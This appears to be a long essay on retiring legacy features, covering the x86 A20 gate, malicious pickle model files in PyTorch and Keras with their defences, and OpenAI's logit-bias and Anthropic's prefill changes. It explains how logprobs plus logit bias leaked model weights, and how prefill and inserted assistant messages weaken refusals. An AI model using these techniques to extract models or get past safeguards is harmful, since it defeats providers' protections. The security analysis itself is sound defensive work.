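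In this case Microsoft knew exactly who depended on the unsafe program. They were paying customers with recent games, and Microsoft could not alter the discs they had bought. No Xbox customer relied on the A20 gate, however, so Microsoft could have disabled it without harming anyone. Microsoft left the gate in because it had not noticed the danger, so compatibility explains only the failure involving the unsafe program.

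### Confining the gate

On PCs, processor makers restricted the gate before they removed it. According to OS/2 Museum, the gate became a "security liability" over time, and modern processors deliberately ignore the A20M# signal in system management mode and under hardware virtualisation. The site does not explain the danger in either case, but it follows from the gate's effect on the whole machine.

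In system management mode, the processor runs the manufacturer's code for jobs such as power management, hidden from the operating system. This code has more control over the computer than the operating system does, and other software should not be able to interfere with it. If a closed A20 gate still applied in this mode, less trusted software could use the gate to change where the processor fetched the most trusted code's instructions and data.

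Virtualisation lets one computer run several operating systems at once, each with its own share of memory, but a physical A20 gate has a single setting for the whole computer. If one system could close the gate, addresses would change for all the others, which would defeat the purpose of separating them.

The same difficulty arose on a smaller scale inside single processors. IBM had designed the gate for a computer that ran one program at a time, but some Intel processors run two streams of instructions at once and appear to software as two processors. Intel explains in its manual from the mid-2000s that its Xeon MP had one A20M# pin for both, so closing the gate for one closed it for the other.

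According to *x86 architecture*, a technical reference, x86 processors should ignore the A20 signal in system management mode, but those from some manufacturers do not.

Hardly any software was closing the gate by then, so few people would have noticed if the confinement had gone wrong for old programs. Intel once reported a fault that could stop the gate from clearing the 21st bit when an operating system managed memory in large blocks. It advised operating systems to keep the gate open in those conditions, and said it had not seen the fault with any commercially available operating system.

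### Reproducing wrap-around without the gate

Confinement was possible partly because software could do the gate's job. Since the 386, Intel's processors have been able to translate every address a program uses before it reaches memory. They divide memory into pages, normally of 4K each, and look up each page in a table that the operating system controls. The program uses only its own page numbers, and the operating system decides which piece of real memory each number maps to. Two numbers can map to the same piece.

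That is enough to reproduce wrap-around. The first megabyte occupies pages 0 to 255, and the 65,520 bytes that old programs could reach above it fit into the next 16 pages, 256 to 271. To imitate a closed gate, the operating system points the table entries for those 16 pages at the memory that pages 0 to 15 already use. For example, a CALL 5 request to address 1000C0 lands at byte 192 of page 256. The table redirects it to byte 192 of page 0, which is address C0, the DOS entry point. To imitate an open gate, the operating system points the 16 entries at separate memory.

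Microsoft's EMM386 worked this way. In the K5 manual, AMD describes this as the normal method for DOS programs that run as tasks under a more modern operating system. A reader of OS/2 Museum says that OS/2 2.0, Windows 95 and Windows NT all simulated the gate through paging and repaired packed programs as DOS 5 had done.

The physical A20 gate affects everything in the machine, but imitating it with the page table changes only 16 pages for one program, much as a Windows shim redirects a single program. Old software still gets everything it used the gate for.

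Another reader of OS/2 Museum argued that manufacturers should have announced in 1987 that the next generation of processors would not support the gate, and that customers with old programs could then have run a small utility to set up the page table. Necasek disagreed. When Intel released the 486 in 1989, most PCs ran DOS, which did not use page tables by itself, and EXEPACK had added to the number of programs that relied on wrap-around. Intel could not give every customer a utility. Without the gate, its expensive new processor would have failed to run existing programs, and supporting the gate took only a few transistors.

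Necasek is probably right about 1989. The reader's plan would have been more practical a few years later, when Microsoft was supplying EMM386 with DOS and repairing packed programs automatically. But the plan needed a deadline, which no single company could impose by then.

### PC 2001

Intel and Microsoft came closest to setting a deadline in the PC 2001 System Design Guide, which they published in 2000 for manufacturers of Windows computers. They required that the A20M# signal never close the gate, whatever commands software sent. Manufacturers could leave the old circuitry on the board as long as software could no longer use it to affect the processor.

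The PC 2001 rule about the A20 gate covered only some PCs, though popular accounts sometimes present it as the point at which PCs lost the gate. PC 2001 required every computer to drop certain old features, such as user-accessible slots for ISA cards, the expansion cards of early PCs. The rule about the gate is in a separate list, for manufacturers who wanted the operating system to recognise a machine as "legacy-free". Other computers could keep a working gate and still meet the standard.

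The guide explains its reasons in a separate chapter, Intel and Microsoft's *Easy PC Initiative* (2000). Removing old components would make computers cheaper to build and support, and easier to use. Better performance was a secondary reason. The chapter mentions viruses as a maintenance problem but does not give security as a reason for removing old components. It also predicts that users who depended least on these components would adopt the new machines first. The withdrawal was gentle because anyone who needed an old feature could keep buying computers that had it.

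Microsoft endorsed a rule for holding the gate open the year before it released the Xbox, which had a working gate. The rule concerned software commands, so following it might not have stopped an owner who had opened up the console. But it does show that people at Microsoft knew new machines could do without the gate, though the designers of the Xbox's security apparently did not.

The plan worried programmers whose software had no use for wrap-around. Linux needs the gate open to use all of the computer's memory, and opening it reliably was hard. In December 2000 H. Peter Anvin, who wrote software for starting Linux, posted his latest attempt at a method that would work on every machine (Anvin 2000, *That horrible hack from hell called A20*). He was most concerned about certain notebooks with faulty system management code, because they failed without any sign. He thought there might be no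 method that worked on those notebooks and on everything else.

When Anvin read the PC 2001 rules the following month, he objected that they gave software no way to detect that the gate was fixed open, though he had reason to welcome the change itself. A program that had opened the gate and later tried to restore the old setting could not find out that this was impossible. He also wanted manufacturers to keep the BIOS functions that some computers had by then for opening and closing the gate, but to make them do nothing, so that existing software could still call them without harm.

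Dunlap (2001), an Intel engineer writing in a personal capacity, suggested that one of the tables a computer's firmware provides might identify a legacy-free machine. He was unsure this would be enough and admitted it was "not pretty". Anvin replied that reading those tables was out of the question for a startup program of less than 10K. In the same message, he warned that some manufacturers were already using the gate's control bit for other purposes, so an old program that tried to operate the gate might do something else instead.

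Boot loaders such as Anvin's were unusual dependent products because they relied only on the controls for switching off wrap-around, not on wrap-around itself. After a shim has been in place for 16 years, developers have written software to manage it, and they need notice of its removal as much as the original users do.

### The disputed date of removal

It is surprisingly hard to establish when Intel took the gate out of its processors. Some accounts give 2008 and others 2013.

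The earlier date refers to Nehalem, Intel's 2008 processor design. By one account, Nehalem lost only the A20M# pin, and the rest of the computer sent the state of the gate to the processor as a message, which made no difference to software. A missing pin is therefore poor evidence that the function is missing. Manufacturers have treated other old signals the same way. *x86 architecture* describes two signals from early floating-point chips that a processor may implement with either pins or "virtual packets".

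The later date refers to Haswell, which Intel launched in June 2013. People who give this date often cite that month's edition of Intel's manual for system programmers, which states that on newer 64-bit processors "A20M# may be absent". This wording cannot have been an announcement about Haswell, because it was already in edition 32 of the manual. Edition 29 is dated November 2008 (Intel, 2008), so edition 32 probably appeared in 2009. Edition 32 also stated that older operating systems were the main users of the function and that modern ones did not use it. The manual from the mid-2000s had described the pin without suggesting that it might be removed.

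It fits Nehalem better, but Intel did not name a processor. A later edition of the chapter, Intel's *Multiple-Processor Management*, has the same sentence. In both editions Intel also says that the pin provides compatibility with the 286. Necasek calls this a howler, because the gate exists to imitate the 8086. Intel describes the pin's purpose correctly elsewhere in the same manual. By then Intel had kept the pin for about twenty years, and whoever maintained this passage no longer knew what it was for.

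There is little evidence from actual machines. One reader of OS/2 Museum wrote that Intel had announced the end of support in Haswell, yet the gate still "kinda works" in Skylake, a design from 2015. When Necasek asked for details, the reader said the gate had worked but was unsure whether the processor was responsible. The computer's firmware might have been imitating the gate. Around 2018, Necasek wrote only that some recent Intel processors no longer had the function and that he expected the rest to lose it over the next few years.

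Intel most likely removed the gate in stages, starting with the pin in or soon after 2008 and removing the function some years later, perhaps at different times in different products. No one can give an exact date without testing a range of processors or finding a clearer statement from Intel. In the terms used for language models, the gate had no proper deprecation and no retirement date. Programmers learned from a reference manual that it "may be absent" and had to check for themselves whether it was. Intel could withdraw the gate this vaguely because almost nobody was checking, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would face an outcry if they withdrew a model the same way.

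### Had the old software already gone?

Necasek attributes the removal to DOS having been "sufficiently eradicated". The programs that relied on wrap-around were DOS programs. On a new computer with a modern operating system, they either did not run or ran in an emulator that supplied its own wrap-around. A modern operating system opens the gate when it starts and never closes it, so it runs the same if the gate is permanently open.

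Developers stopped selling the old programs and most users moved on, but companies also made decisions that shut out whoever was left. Current 64-bit operating systems do not run 16-bit programs directly, and Microsoft supplies Windows 11 only in a 64-bit version. Intel reports that its firmware no longer natively supports operating systems written for the older way of starting a PC, which rules out DOS. Each of these decisions affected far more software than the gate had. Once they had all taken effect, the gate had no users left on new machines, so removing it made no practical difference.

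Compatibility was the real reason for keeping the gate until the early 1990s, when DOS was everywhere and packed programs were common. That explanation weakened each year afterwards. From 2000 Intel and Microsoft were willing to hold the gate open on new machines, and Windows NT had never needed it closed. The gate probably stayed so long because keeping it took little effort, and whoever removed it would have had to prove that nobody would complain.

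Security seems to have had little influence on when the gate was withdrawn. The reasons Intel and Microsoft published in 2000 were about cost and convenience, and the Xbox attack was still secret when the guide's legacy-free machines were supposed to be on sale. Manufacturers responded to the security problem by restricting the gate where it was most dangerous. That solved much of the problem and broke almost nothing, but it also removed the most urgent reason to withdraw the gate entirely.

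### Intel's attempt to remove more

In May 2023 Intel published a draft of X86S, a simplified processor design that would have removed many old features at once. Every Intel 64-bit processor starts in the same state as the original 8086, and the operating system has to take it through older modes to reach 64-bit mode. An X86S processor would have started in 64-bit mode. It would also have lost 16-bit addressing, the two privilege levels (of four) that modern software does not use, and support for an interrupt controller from early PCs.

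Ordinary 32-bit applications would have kept working, and Intel expected the changes to affect only operating systems. It proposed that virtualisation software imitate the missing features for old operating systems, an approach that had worked for the A20 gate. Intel asked the industry for comments on the draft.

Intel revised the X86S draft in June 2024 and abandoned it that December. Its explanation was one sentence about "inputs from the ecosystem", followed by a promise to maintain software compatibility. Intel has not published those inputs, so it is unclear whether anyone identified products that would have failed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel terminates x86S initiative* connects the decision to the x86 Ecosystem Advisory Group, which Intel had formed with AMD, Google and other companies a few months earlier. Intel and AMD make nearly all x86 processors, and their products have to run the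 same software, so a major change needs both companies. The article also mentions Intel's layoffs and its search for a new chief executive as possible factors. It was unclear at the time whether the group would adopt any of the X86S changes.

The benefits may also have been too small to justify a dispute. In an earlier discussion on OS/2 Museum, a reader guessed that a processor with only 64-bit features would be about 5% smaller, and Necasek thought even that was very optimistic. Old features take up little room on a modern chip. Their main drawback is the complexity they add, which is harder to measure.

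The modes that X86S would have removed are nearly as old as the need the gate served, and applications have little use for most of them. But current operating systems still pass through them briefly each time the computer starts. X86S would therefore have required a new startup procedure for every operating system, whereas most needed no change when the gate was removed.

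## PyTorch and Keras: model files that can run code when loaded

For years, anyone who opened a stranger's PyTorch or Keras model file could end up running the stranger's code. This was a more direct danger than the A20 gate, which was of little use to attackers on an ordinary PC. PyTorch and Keras are free software libraries for building, training and running models. Developers share trained models mostly through Hugging Face, a website that hosted 2.7 million of them in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Unlike a model that OpenAI hosts, a shared model runs on the user's own computer, and its maker cannot withdraw copies already downloaded.

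### How a model file can run code

A model is mostly weights, which PyTorch keeps in grids of numbers called tensors. A file that held only numbers could not run code when loaded. But PyTorch saves files with pickle, a standard Python module that can store almost any object a program has built.

A pickle file is a small program. Python rebuilds the stored object by carrying out the file's instructions in order. Most of them create numbers, text and lists, but some fetch functions from the software installed on the computer, and others call those functions. Libraries use these function calls to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run their own commands while the file loads, before the user runs the model.

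Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *PickleBall* that programmers have known about the danger since at least 2011. Some malicious models on Hugging Face stole passwords and keys, and others gave an attacker remote control of the machine. Known cases are few compared with the millions of models on the site. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, cite researchers who found 91 malicious models in three months of monitoring.

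An intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, attacked the training of large models partly by hiding code in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The usual advice to load files only from people you trust would not have stopped the intern.

### Why pickle lasted

Pickle was convenient because a developer could save anything with one line of code. PyTorch recommends saving only a model's "state dict", a table that lists its tensors by name, but whoever loads the table must already have the code that defines the model. Many libraries stored more than the state dict. Ultralytics, which makes the popular YOLO models for recognising objects in images, saves Python objects built from its own code. Models made with flair, a library for analysing text, can include records of their training.

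Kellas and colleagues listed the functions called by the files in 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories (folders that each hold the files for one shared model) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them, or 15.4%, at least one file called a function outside the short list that PyTorch's protected mode allows. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

The other 85% used pickle only as a file format, and would have loaded equally well if PyTorch had never let files call arbitrary functions. PyTorch started from a much better position than IBM did with the A20 gate, because anyone can inspect a pickle file and see what it calls, while IBM could not find out which programs relied on wrap-around.

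### The change of default

PyTorch introduced the protected mode in late 2022 as `weights_only`, an option in `torch.load`, its function for opening saved files. The option was off by default. When it is on, PyTorch reads the file with its own restricted version of pickle, which allows only the types on a fixed list. PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* gives the original list, which covers numbers, text, true-or-false values, lists, dictionaries, tensors and a few related types.

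From version 2.4, PyTorch warned developers that the default would change. In November 2024 it turned the option on by default in its nightly builds, which are daily test versions, and a PyTorch developer explained the decision on the project's forum (mikaylagawarecki, in *BC-Breaking Change*). Version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, was the first stable version with the new default. In the release announcement, PyTorch called the change an important security improvement and acknowledged that it would break existing code.

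State dicts made of ordinary tensors loaded as before. Files containing a whole model object failed to load, as did many containing arrays from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. The error message listed two remedies. Developers could set `weights_only=False`, with a warning to do so only for files from a trusted source, or keep the protection on and add the types named in the message to the permitted list.

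The first remedy is an opt-out, a setting that restores the old behaviour after a safer default has been introduced. It is the easier of the two remedies because it takes one word and always covers everything in the file. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* recommends `weights_only=False` for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object. For people who cannot edit the program that loads the file, the document also describes a setting outside the program that restores the old default wherever the code does not set `weights_only`.

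PyTorch's default exposes unsafe habits early, whereas the closed A20 gate hid faults in new programs from their authors. A developer who saves a whole model object today will probably see it fail to load the first time anyone tries, while it is still easy to save it another way.

### How projects responded

Many projects restored the old setting. For example, vviitani-amd proposed a change to fairseq, Meta's toolkit for training translation and other language models. The change adds `weights_only=False` to the loading code so that fairseq works "in the same way as previously", and its description does not discuss security. When FastSAM, an image model that Ultralytics supports, stopped loading, a user suggested the same fix and argued that it was safe because the file came from the official release.

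That argument is sound for the official file, but the setting applies to any file a user loads with the same line of code, including one from a stranger.

The maintainers of flair also switched the protection off inside their library, so someone who calls flair's own loading function gets the old behaviour without ever seeing the setting. The maintainers had a real difficulty, because none of the 18 flair models that Kellas and colleagues tested would load with the protection on. Developers who see PyTorch's error message are meant to judge whether they trust the file, but flair's maintainers made that decision in advance for every file their users would open.

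Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for code that loads risky models. Of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security company's scanner had flagged, they found the names of 3,757 in 5,040 repositories. In a smaller set of Python files, they traced 533 places where a program loaded a flagged pickle model without protection. In 272 of these, the loading function offered no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had left out or turned off an available one.

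These figures probably overstate the danger. The 261 include programs that call `torch.load` without mentioning `weights_only`, and PyTorch 2.6 or later protects those automatically. A flagged model may also be harmless. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which PickleScan, one of the scanners Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models. That many false alarms give developers some reason to ignore the warnings.

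### Older formats that escaped the protection

On 18 April 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, published a record of a flaw in PyTorch's protected loading mode (*CVE-2025-32434* (2025)). In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious file could run code even with `weights_only=True`. In its advisory, PyTorch rates the flaw critical and credits Ji'an Zhou with finding it (*GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), reproduced in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software). The flaw exposed users who had turned on the protection because they knew that loading without it was unsafe.

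The bypass seems to have relied on a second file format. Besides pickle files, `torch.load` accepted models saved as TorchScript, another PyTorch format, and passed them to a separate loader that did not apply the restriction. PyTorch has since blocked this whenever the protected mode is on.

PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.6, the same release that changed the default. Teams that stayed on 2.5.1 because 2.6 would not load their files kept the flaw. Upgrading and then setting `weights_only=False` did not help either, because the fix repaired the protection that this setting turns off. In May 2025 a developer asked how to apply the fix to the much older version 2.1.2, and that December Debian, a version of Linux that maintains old software for years, issued a notice about the flaw.

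In Keras, the old file format was plainly responsible. A Keras model can include a Lambda layer, a step that the model's author writes as ordinary Python code. Keras's current file format describes the rest of the model in JSON, and a setting called safe mode, on by default, blocks Python code stored in Lambda layers. Keras also still opens its older H5 files so that people can use models they saved years ago. But *CVE-2025-9905* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, records that Keras did not apply safe mode to H5 files, so they could run code even when the user had explicitly asked for safe mode. OSV's advisory *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) covers the same flaw and emphasises that Keras ignored the setting silently.

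Keras's documentation did mention that safe mode applied only to the newer format. Digregorio and colleagues, who reported the flaw, thought users would reasonably trust a setting with "safe" in its name, and practitioners they surveyed tended to trust such labels. Google, which handles security reports for Keras, marked their report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and said it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary. The researchers then approached the Keras maintainers, who fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by passing the setting to the code that loads H5 files. Anyone with an old H5 file that contains a Lambda layer presumably now has to turn safe mode off to open it.

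Google had some reason to doubt safe mode. The same researchers had found two other ways to bypass it, and both worked in the new format. In the first, Keras read a description of the model's layers from the JSON and fetched any functions it named without checking them properly. JSON cannot run code by itself, but a program that follows instructions in a JSON file can be as dangerous as pickle.

According to PyTorch, `weights_only=True` does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program, and a malicious file might still corrupt memory. The current *torch.load* page lists this protected mode as the default but still carries a warning never to load data from an untrusted source.

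### Safetensors

In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format with no means of carrying code. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A file starts with the length of its header. The header, written in JSON, lists details such as each tensor's name and data type, and the rest of the file contains the tensors' values. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker could only exploit a bug in the program that reads the file. The format has undergone independent security audits.

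Safetensors cannot store a model's design, so the user's software has to supply it. Libraries already contain the code for common designs. For a new design, its developers may put Python files in the repository beside the weights, and Hugging Face's Transformers library runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such custom code on five sites. A download can still be unsafe when its weights are in a safe format, but the custom code is in files that a person can read before agreeing to run them.

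Hugging Face built a tool that converts PyTorch files to safetensors and offers the result to the repository's owner. Casey and colleagues found that the tool had made offers to 35,094 repositories by August 2024, and that 83.5% of the offers were still open. Owners accepted 93% of the offers that Hugging Face staff had made with the tool. In the few offers that people had discussed, owners wanted to check that the converted model behaved the same, and some reported files that crashed or gave worse results. One developer cared more about faster loading than about security.

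Repositories that accepted the conversion rarely deleted the pickle file. Among older repositories that had added safetensors, 98.7% kept their PyTorch files too. Deleting these files could break any program that loads them by name, but keeping them leaves the unsafe copy available.

The conversion tool opened the old files with `torch.load`, and in February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use this to take over the tool.

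### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall for the files that PyTorch's protected mode rejects. PyTorch applies one list of permitted types to every file unless a developer extends it. PickleBall makes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the model's definition, and works out which types the model can contain and which functions Python must call to rebuild them. When someone loads a file, PickleBall allows only those types and functions.

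Python code is hard to analyse completely, so the list may omit something harmless. PickleBall therefore replaces any item not on the list with an empty placeholder and continues. It raises an error only if the program later tries to use the placeholder.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 benign ones from 16 libraries. They compared it with PyTorch's protected mode and with two scanners, ModelScan and ModelTracer, which flag signs of an attack.

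| Defence | Benign models accepted (of 252) | Malicious models caught (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 236 | 75 |
| ModelTracer | 252 | 44 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 157 | 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 | 84 |

PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the benign models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's mode, and both blocked every malicious one. The test contained a high proportion of difficult files, including 51 from one YOLO library, so PyTorch's mode would reject a smaller share of models in ordinary use. PickleBall loaded 17 of the 18 flair models, which suggests that flair's maintainers could have protected users without breaking the library. It loaded only 15 of the 51 YOLO models, mainly because the files used inconsistent names for the same code.

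One failure came from legacy support. A model made with an old version of PyAnnote, a speech analysis library, needed a piece of code that the maintainers had since emptied and kept only so that old files would load. Nothing else in the library used that code, so PickleBall left it off the list.

PickleBall has limits as a general solution. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before they could analyse it. An attacker might also be able to do harm using only permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack.

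### How much pickle remains

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues surveyed 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% offered only pickle files. Repositories with pickle files were downloaded 2.1 billion times a month, up from 500 million two years earlier.

The rise looks worse than it is. The number of repositories in the survey grew about sevenfold over the same period, so downloads of almost everything must have increased. About 1.7 billion of the monthly downloads came from repositories that also had a safetensors version, and the figures don't show which file people loaded.

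A newer count suggests that model developers are moving away from pickle. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle files in 929, or 9.3%. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's 44.9%, because that survey included older repositories. The difference does suggest that much of the remaining pickle is in files saved years ago. But large companies still publish new pickle files, and the most popular in the count, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

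Safetensors and PyTorch's new default have probably both contributed, but neither study separates their effects. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released recent language models as safetensors, but some people who trained and shared adapted versions added a pickle file recording their training settings.

### Could PyTorch remove the opt-out?

PyTorch can load weights without running code from the file, with little disruption to most users. But one setting still restores the old behaviour, and the people who choose it are often not the people at risk. Removing the setting would protect users of libraries such as flair, whether or not the libraries' maintainers agreed.

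It would also make some old files unreadable in new versions of PyTorch. Many of the people who made them probably no longer maintain them, and a file may be the only copy of a model that someone still uses. Owners of such files would have good reason to stay on an old version, as some did after 2.6, and so miss later security fixes.

A narrower opt-out looks more practical. PyTorch already lets developers permit individual types, and PickleBall could produce most of the list of permitted types for many libraries. Files that still failed to load could go through a separate converter, on a machine that holds no sensitive data, which would save the weights as safetensors. Developers would then need to trust an old file once, during conversion, instead of every time a program loaded it. PyTorch has not set a deadline for conversion, and the slow response to Hugging Face's converter suggests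 that few developers would convert their files without one.

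## Two features withdrawn from language model APIs

A company that hosts its own models can change what its API accepts from one day to the next, whereas PyTorch cannot change a model file that someone has already downloaded. In March 2024 OpenAI altered logit bias, a setting that had helped researchers extract part of a model. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped accepting prefill, but only on its new models. Prefill let developers write the opening words of a model's reply. Developers had been using both features for ordinary work.

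### Token probabilities and logit bias

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The next token is normally a random choice weighted by these probabilities. OpenAI's API could also return the five most probable tokens at each step, with the log probability of each.

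These figures give developers a rough measure of the model's confidence. When a model sorts headlines into "Arts" and "Sports", its reply is a single word, but the probabilities show whether it was nearly certain or almost evenly split. OpenAI also suggests using them to decide when an autocomplete feature should offer a word, and to reduce invented answers in products that look up documents before replying.

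Logit bias lets a developer add a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens before the model calculates the probabilities. Adding 1 multiplies a token's odds against any other token by e, or about 2.7. If "yes" and "no" were the only options and equally likely, a bias of 1 on "yes" would raise its probability from 50% to 73%. A bias of 100 practically forces a token and −100 practically bans it. Researchers used logit bias to keep replies within a fixed set of words and to imitate the effects of fine-tuning (further training on a developer's own examples) without changing the model.

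*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that combining the two features leaked the weights of a model's last layer. Extracting them cost under $20 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models and an estimated $2,000 to $8,000 for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 had the same weakness.

The researchers knew of no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and saw no obvious way to extend the method to the rest of the model. But the layer reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its total size, which providers usually keep secret. At OpenAI's request, the researchers did not publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, which gave permission for the tests and confirmed the results. The researchers told the affected providers before publishing.

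### Which remedy would break the least?

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, the researchers discuss several ways to stop the leak or make it more expensive to exploit.

| Remedy | Effect on the leak | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Stops this method | No more steering of replies towards chosen words, or imitation of fine-tuning |
| Replace it with a list of banned tokens | Stops this method | Developers could ban words but not favour them or make small adjustments |
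| Refuse requests that use both features | Makes it about ten times more expensive | Breaks products that need both at once |
| Add random noise to the scores | Stops it if there is enough noise | Could make the model less useful |
| Limit the biased requests allowed for each prompt | Keeps an attacker from collecting enough data | Restricts heavy users, and the provider must keep a shared record of everyone's requests, which threatens privacy |

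They also considered redesigning the model's last layer, which would have left the API unchanged but made the model less efficient. Providers could instead look for suspicious patterns of requests, although attackers have often evaded such detectors.

OpenAI had used the third remedy before. Developers could once see the probability a model assigned to the text of their own prompt, by requesting token probabilities together with a setting called `echo`. In 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting that combination but still allowed each setting alone.

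Its response in March 2024 was narrower than any remedy in the table. Logit bias still influenced which token the model chose, but it no longer changed the probabilities that the API reported. Developers could still use both features in one request.

Some developers had relied on that effect. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one of them described giving a bias of 100 to a few tokens so that only those would appear in the list of most probable tokens. The developers in the thread first wondered whether they had the wrong version of OpenAI's software, then worked out from their own results what had changed. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another developer dated the change to about 4 March and pointed out that the API could now report 20 tokens instead of five. The longer list probably helped many people who were sorting text into a few categories,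 since the category names would usually be on it. But it was not a complete substitute, and in a later thread, *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer was still asking for a way to get the probabilities of chosen words.

Google also changed its API, but the paper's main text does not describe how. OpenAI's change did not stop the leak completely. Carlini and colleagues reported that logit bias could still reveal the same information, at a higher cost, even when the API reported no probabilities. They expected providers to find it hard to hide this information permanently, partly because the public wants the features.

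Outsiders also had a good reason to want some of this information. Another research team independently found the same leak and saw it as a way to hold providers accountable. Token probabilities can help customers check whether a provider has quietly substituted a different model, and they are better evidence of this than the text of the replies. If OpenAI had withdrawn them altogether, it would have protected its models but made it harder for customers to check what they were paying for.

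In 2026 OpenAI still offers logit bias, with the same range of −100 to 100, on supported models in its Chat Completions API. Token probabilities are also still available, and they still reveal small details of the models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues used them in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* to work out the format in which several OpenAI and Google models store their scores. For example, GPT-4o uses 16-bit numbers where GPT-4 used 32-bit ones. This reveals much less than a layer of weights would, so it seems reasonable to accept the leak and keep a useful feature.

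### What developers did with prefill

A request to Anthropic's Claude models contains the conversation so far as a list of messages, each from the user or the assistant. The list normally ends with a user message, and Claude writes the next one. Prefill let the developer end the list with an unfinished assistant message, which Claude continued from its last word as though it had written the beginning itself.

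Developers most often used prefill to force a format. If the developer supplied the opening brace of a JSON object, Claude would almost always continue in JSON and could not put a friendly sentence before it. Developers also used prefill to resume a reply that had been cut off, to repeat reminders in long conversations, and to get past unnecessary refusals. Anthropic had encouraged the practice, and its documentation for Claude 4.5 listed a page called "Prefill Claude's response" among its prompting techniques.

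Published safety tests have found that prefill can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

Anthropic removed support for prefill in Claude Opus 4.6, which it launched on 5 February 2026. Requests to the model that end with an assistant message now return an error. Anthropic announced the change in one sentence of the launch announcement in its *Claude Platform release notes*, and the notes for the preceding months contain no warning. The restriction also applies to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models, and it reached Anthropic's smallest models with Claude Haiku 5.5. Earlier models continued to accept prefill.

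Anthropic says in *Prompting best practices* that it withdrew prefill because its models are now intelligent enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most uses no longer require it. It gives no safety reason there or in the release notes.

The system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, does not give a reason either, but it describes how the removal affected Anthropic's tests. Anthropic let its automated auditor keep using prefill because it helps a little in getting the model to describe itself. It told the model that scores the tests to ignore the resulting behaviour in many of the scores, since the public could no longer produce it. Developers can still add complete assistant messages earlier in a conversation, including ones Claude never wrote. Anthropic still tests whether harmful messages of this kind influence the model, and found Opus 4.6 slightly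 less vulnerable to them than Opus 4.5.

### How good were the substitutes?

For fixed formats, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, its version of the mode that forces replies to follow a set structure. This is better than prefill for most programs that read JSON, because prefilling an opening brace controls only how the reply starts. Anthropic began testing structured outputs in November 2025 and finished testing them on its own API on 29 January 2026, a week before the new model launched without prefill. Structured outputs also worked on the 4.5 models, so developers could rewrite their code before changing models. Customers using Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry still had only the test version.

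The other substitutes are mostly written instructions. To avoid an introductory sentence, a developer can tell Claude to respond directly, and can delete the sentence if it still appears. To resume an interrupted reply, the developer quotes the end of it in a new user message and asks Claude to continue. Anthropic says that Claude is now much better at judging when to refuse, and that a clear request should be enough to avoid mistaken refusals.

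These instructions probably work most of the time, but they are less reliable than prefill, which let a developer set the exact first words of a reply. Claude can misinterpret an instruction or fail to follow it. When it resumes a long text, it may repeat a phrase or begin a new sentence in the middle of an old one. A person reading the reply would hardly mind, but a program that joins the two pieces automatically might produce nonsense.

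As a substitute for prefill when sorting text into categories, Anthropic had suggested giving Claude a tool (a function that the model can call) with a fixed list of permitted labels. Developers could guarantee an answer in this form by forcing Claude to use the tool. Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, rejects forced tool use, as does Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* recommends structured outputs or a stricter version of ordinary tool use instead. Developers who had replaced prefill with forced tool use therefore had to rewrite that code before moving to these models.

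### Products that used prefill by accident

One developer complained that Anthropic had removed prefill without a deprecation period, and that replacing it throughout a large program was not quick. The developer published a compatibility shim that intercepts each prefilled request and turns the prefilled text into an instruction to start the response with exactly those words. This avoids rewriting the program, but it works only if Claude follows the instruction.

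The complaint is only partly fair. Existing requests did not fail on 5 February, because programs that named an older model continued to use it. But developers who wanted the new model had reason to be annoyed, since they learned about the removal only when the model was already on sale. Even a month's notice would have let them prepare.

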